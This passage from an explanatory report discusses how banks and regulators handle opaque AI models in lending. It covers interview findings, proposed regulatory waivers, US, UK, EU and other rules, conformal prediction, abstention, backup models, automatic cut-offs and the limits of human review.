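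### What people in finance look for

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, including developers, managers and people with internal regulatory roles. They asked each person to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain the ranking. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that a system must meet before being considered for use. Some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding often determined whether staff would then adopt the system.

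One developer built a credit model for a bank in Asia using unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. Business staff were used to regression coefficients and could not follow charts of the model's SHAP values, so the developer had to sort the effects into simple descriptions, such as whether risk rose or fell with each feature. The bank adopted the model and expanded its credit card base by 40%. Another interviewee used a language model to put Shapley values into plain words, which adds a second opaque model that might describe the first incorrectly.

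Two managers at one bank told Evite and colleagues that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black boxes such as neural networks in decision-making. The published position seems less strict. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the Authority asked banks in its 2023 report to balance performance against explainability and avoid unnecessary complexity, and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk. The managers may have been describing how supervisors treat their own bank, or caution beyond what the rules require.

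The interviews are useful evidence of how people in finance reason about these choices, but not of how common each view is. Evite and colleagues chose interviewees partly through their own contacts. Most interviewees worked in Europe, and they may not have mentioned abandoned projects. The ranking also separates compliance from explainability, although the two overlap. One interviewee said that a system without explainability would not get approval, so for that person compliance included explainability.

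### A conditional waiver

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose how financial regulators could allow some models that fall short of explainability standards. The proposal is their own view and not a BIS standard. Regulators could first require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Developers would compare the two in scenarios with substantially different inputs, since a model that does better only in ordinary conditions may not be worth the added opacity.

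The waiver itself would apply only if the complex model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", the gap in explainability is limited, and the risk of the particular use is acceptable. In return, the regulator would require safeguards, which could include:

- frequent tests of whether the outputs are stable and repeatable, some of them by third parties
- continuous monitoring of outputs, with stronger data governance and human oversight
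- circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations
- readiness to withdraw a high-impact model quickly once a flaw appears.

Using complex models to calculate regulatory capital, the money a bank must hold against losses, requires more caution because a model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold less. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing these models only for some kinds of exposure, or setting a stricter output floor. The Basel III rules for banks already set the floor at 72.5%. If the standard method gives a bank €100 million of risk-weighted assets, its own models cannot reduce the total below €72.5 million. A floor of 85% would raise that minimum to €85 million. The floor limits how much the bank can benefit from a model that underestimates risk, and the regulator can enforce it without understanding the model.

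Guidelines on model risk call for closer scrutiny of riskier models and often count complexity as a source of risk, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strictest demands for explanation. The proposal addresses this odd result, which, without some exception, might force a bank to reject a model that would have reduced its losses.

But the conditions are hard to apply. There is no accepted measure of an explainability gap, and the proposal does not specify how large an improvement counts as significant. Suppose the lender's boosted-tree model would save £120,000 a year compared with its additive model. Supervisors might disagree about whether that is significant. A large language model would probably fail the condition that the gap be limited, however well it performed.

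Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also describe a more cautious approach that insurance supervisors have suggested, in which an insurer uses a complex model only to challenge and improve a traditional one. The lender could likewise base its decisions on its additive model and use a boosted-tree model to score the same applications in the background. If the two models' scores differ mainly for people with short contracts and high rent, the additive model may need a term for that pair of features. The lender would gain some of the boosted-tree model's extra accuracy without using it to make decisions.

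### US guidance

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 principles with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to AI models in general but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If the lender were a large US bank, the guidance would therefore apply to its default model but not to its agent.

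Under the guidance, models within its scope do not need a full explanation. Validators are supposed to assess conceptual soundness, which traditionally meant examining the theory behind a model. The regulators now accept that for some models, using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical. A bank could therefore support a boosted-tree model with SHAP values and a comparison with an additive model, despite the known weaknesses of SHAP. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.

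The Federal Reserve also states that failing to follow the guidance will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still apply, so US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, whatever model they use. When the OCC (2026) issued the guidance, it added that the regulators planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

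In November the OCC published a framework called "Super Intelligence" to help its examiners assess those systems. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. For the lender, letting its agent send refusal letters without review could therefore matter more than switching to a larger language model.

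Explainability is one of several factors in the OCC's supervisory framework, along with whether an action can be reversed, how much the system does on its own, and how much data and software it can access, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An opaque agent could therefore be acceptable for a reversible, low-impact task. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but opacity makes it harder to know what an agent might do and to judge the consequences. Restricting what the agent can do makes that judgement more reliable.

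The framework creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Banks will probably read it closely anyway, since it shows what examiners may ask.

### Other financial regulators

Canada's regulator, OSFI, has put more emphasis on understanding. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that its 2023 draft of guideline E-23 expected validators to make sure the relevant people could understand a model. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. In India, a committee set up by the central bank recommended in August 2025 that AI in finance should be "understandable by design". Both approaches allow models more complex than a scorecard, because what counts as understandable depends on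 the audience.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has declined to write rules specifically for AI. Firms struggled to work out how the existing rules applied, and a parliamentary committee called for practical guidance by the end of 2026. In October the FCA responded with examples of good and poor practice, which cover the treatment of customers, governance and operational resilience (LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026). In November it set out its expectations for agents, including that firms must communicate transparently (O'Hanlon, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, 2026). The FCA therefore judges a UK firm by how it treats its customers and has no separate test of whether the firm's model is interpretable.

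### The EU right to an explanation

EU law gives rights to people affected by a model's decisions, even if a bank's supervisor has accepted the model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A company therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee approve the result.

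A second ruling, in February 2025, clarified what the person must receive. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

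The EU AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when the decision significantly harms a person's interests. It can apply even when a human makes the final decision based on the system's output.

None of these rules bans black boxes outright. The lender could tell a refused applicant that the default model would have approved them with £2,000 less debt, and check this by running the model again. Its agent, however, might refuse the original application in nine runs out of ten, but in only two out of ten after the lender removes a missed payment from the bank statement. The lender could then truthfully say that the missed payment made refusal much more likely, but not that the application would have succeeded without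 it.

### Conformal prediction

When nobody can explain a model, the lender needs safeguards that work by observing its outputs. Conformal prediction, one of the few such safeguards with a mathematical guarantee, turns any model's single prediction into a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

Suppose the lender's agent estimates annual incomes from bank statements, and the lender wants ranges that are right 90% of the time. Staff take n = 99 statements that nobody used to train or adjust the agent, establish the true incomes and record the size of each error. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position

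k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where α is the accepted failure rate, here 0.1, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th error is £1,800, the lender adds and subtracts £1,800 from each new estimate. An estimate of £24,000 becomes a range from £22,200 to £25,800.

If the new applicant comes from the same population as the other 99, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th of the original errors. This proof does not depend on how the agent works, so a poor model has the same guarantee as a good one, but with wider ranges.

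The 90% is an average over all applicants and over all the samples of 99 that the lender might have drawn. With this sample size, the true coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%. Coverage may also differ widely between groups. If the ranges are right for 95% of ordinary applicants but only 45% of seasonal workers, and seasonal workers are 10% of applicants, the overall figure is still 90%. The lender can calibrate the ranges separately for seasonal workers, but only if it already suspects that the ranges are less reliable for them.

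Drift removes the guarantee, because new applicants no longer come from the same population as the sample. Suppose several banks redesign their statements and this doubles all the agent's errors. An error is now below £1,800 only if it would have been below £900 before. If 70% of the old errors were below £900, the ranges now contain the true income 70% of the time, but the software still labels them as 90% ranges.

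Some newer methods widen the ranges after each miss and narrow them after successes, which can keep the long-run share of ranges that contain the true value near 90% even when conditions change. But these methods require the true value soon after each prediction, so they suit income estimates much better than predictions of default.

### Abstention

A system can also abstain, which means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. One way to choose which cases to pass on is to use the income ranges. If the lender requires an income of at least £23,000, an application with a range from £22,200 to £25,800 goes to staff because the income could be on either side of the minimum. An application with a range from £30,000 to £33,600 doesn't need to go to staff, because the whole range is above the minimum.

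The lender can set a more general rule by comparing costs. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, q the chance that the reviewer is wrong, C the cost of a mistake and r the cost of a review. Referring the case is worthwhile when

pC > r + qC

If a mistake costs £1,000, a review costs £10 and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time, the agent should refer a case when its own chance of error is above 3%. Leaving out the reviewers' error rate is a common mistake. It would lower the threshold to 1% and send reviewers many cases that the agent would handle better.

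Abstention works only if the agent is less certain when it is wrong. Suppose the agent makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 applications, and 30 of them are among the 200 applications it is least certain about. Referring those 200 lowers the error rate on the rest from 4% to 1.25%. If the agent's certainty were unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 would include about eight mistakes, and the error rate on the rest would stay at 4%. The lender can check how the two are related on past applications before relying on abstention.

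Shortcuts are a particular problem for this method. A chest X-ray network that relies on the metal marker may be most certain where the marker is clearest, even if it has missed the disease. Language models can also be overconfident, as one interviewee in the study by Evite and colleagues warned. People therefore still need to check a random sample of the cases that the system decides itself.

### Simple backups and automatic cut-offs

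Engineers have long used simple, well-understood systems to protect against failures in complex ones. In a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs a machine in normal conditions. If the machine approaches an unsafe state, a separate monitor hands control to a simpler, more thoroughly verified backup controller. The complex controller can be opaque, because the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the backup.

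This works best when engineers can define an unsafe state and the backup has time to act. For an aircraft, that state might be a speed close to a stall. A bad loan has no such clear boundary, but the lender can approximate one with its additive model. If the black box predicts a default risk of 2% and the additive model predicts 15%, the software can refer the loan to staff instead of approving it automatically. This check catches large disagreements but not errors that both models share, such as those caused by a feed that sends monthly incomes instead of annual ones.

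The backup also has to be ready. If the lender keeps its old scorecard for emergencies but has not checked it for three years, switching to it could replace one unreliable system with another. Staff who process applications by hand only during failures may be slow or out of practice.

An automatic cut-off stops a system when a measured quantity crosses a limit. People may be too slow to do this themselves. In 2012, a faulty software release at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Its engineers could read the code, which was ordinary software, but nobody understood the fault quickly enough for that to help.

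Suppose the lender's agent normally approves 60% of 1,000 applications a day. The daily rate would vary by chance with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a cut-off that stops the agent when the rate falls below 55% or rises above 65% would cause a false alarm only about once every two years. It would quickly stop an agent that began to approve everyone. But if the agent wrongly began to approve all seasonal workers, who make up 2% of applicants, the overall rate would rise by less than a point, too little to trigger the cut-off.

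A limit on the total amount can contain a failure even when the rate looks normal. If the lender usually lends £3 million a day and stops the agent at £4 million, a sudden fault can add at most about £1 million of loans that day. The lender does not need to estimate how likely the fault is. The cut-off should run in separate software that the agent has no permission to change, and staff should test it regularly.

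Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve already ask banks about kill switches during routine examinations. Stopping an agent is of limited use if the lender cannot process applications without it. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that, for more autonomous or consequential uses, banks test how they would suspend a system, continue their work and recover.

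### How well human reviewers catch errors

Regulators often treat human oversight as a way to compensate for opacity. The OCC distinguishes between two forms, as Morrison Foerster explains. A human in the loop approves each output before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. At two minutes per application, approving all 1,000 of the lender's daily applications would take about 33 hours of work a day, so having a human on the loop is cheaper. But that person will see most mistakes only after they have happened, if at all.

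Experiments suggest that even careful reviewers miss many errors. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
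| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did better than the others but still gave the right answer less than half the time. The study was small, and radiologists may behave differently when they are responsible for real patients, but the differences are large enough to take seriously.

Explanations do not necessarily solve this problem. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. This supports Ghassemi and colleagues' argument that a weak explanation can be worse than none. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone.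 A reviewer is therefore most useful when they have information or skill that the model lacks.

Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. Suppose the agent is wrong about 10 of 1,000 applications. A reviewer corrects five of them but wrongly overrules 1% of the 990 correct decisions. The number of mistakes rises from 10 to about 15. If e is the agent's error rate, c the share of its mistakes that reviewers correct and w the share of its correct decisions that they spoil, review reduces the total only when

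c·e > w·(1 − e)

This condition gets harder to meet as the agent becomes more accurate. Reviewers have fewer mistakes to find, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. There are also more correct decisions that reviewers could wrongly change.

The lender can measure both rates by occasionally inserting applications with known answers, some with a wrong recommendation. Airport security services test their staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted mistakes, the lender can estimate that review removes roughly 60% of similar mistakes. It would learn less about the kinds of mistakes nobody thought to plant, so it could also ask reviewers to decide a random sample of cases before they see the agent's recommendation. This takes longer, but the recommendation cannot influence them, and the disagreements may reveal faults that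 nobody was looking for.
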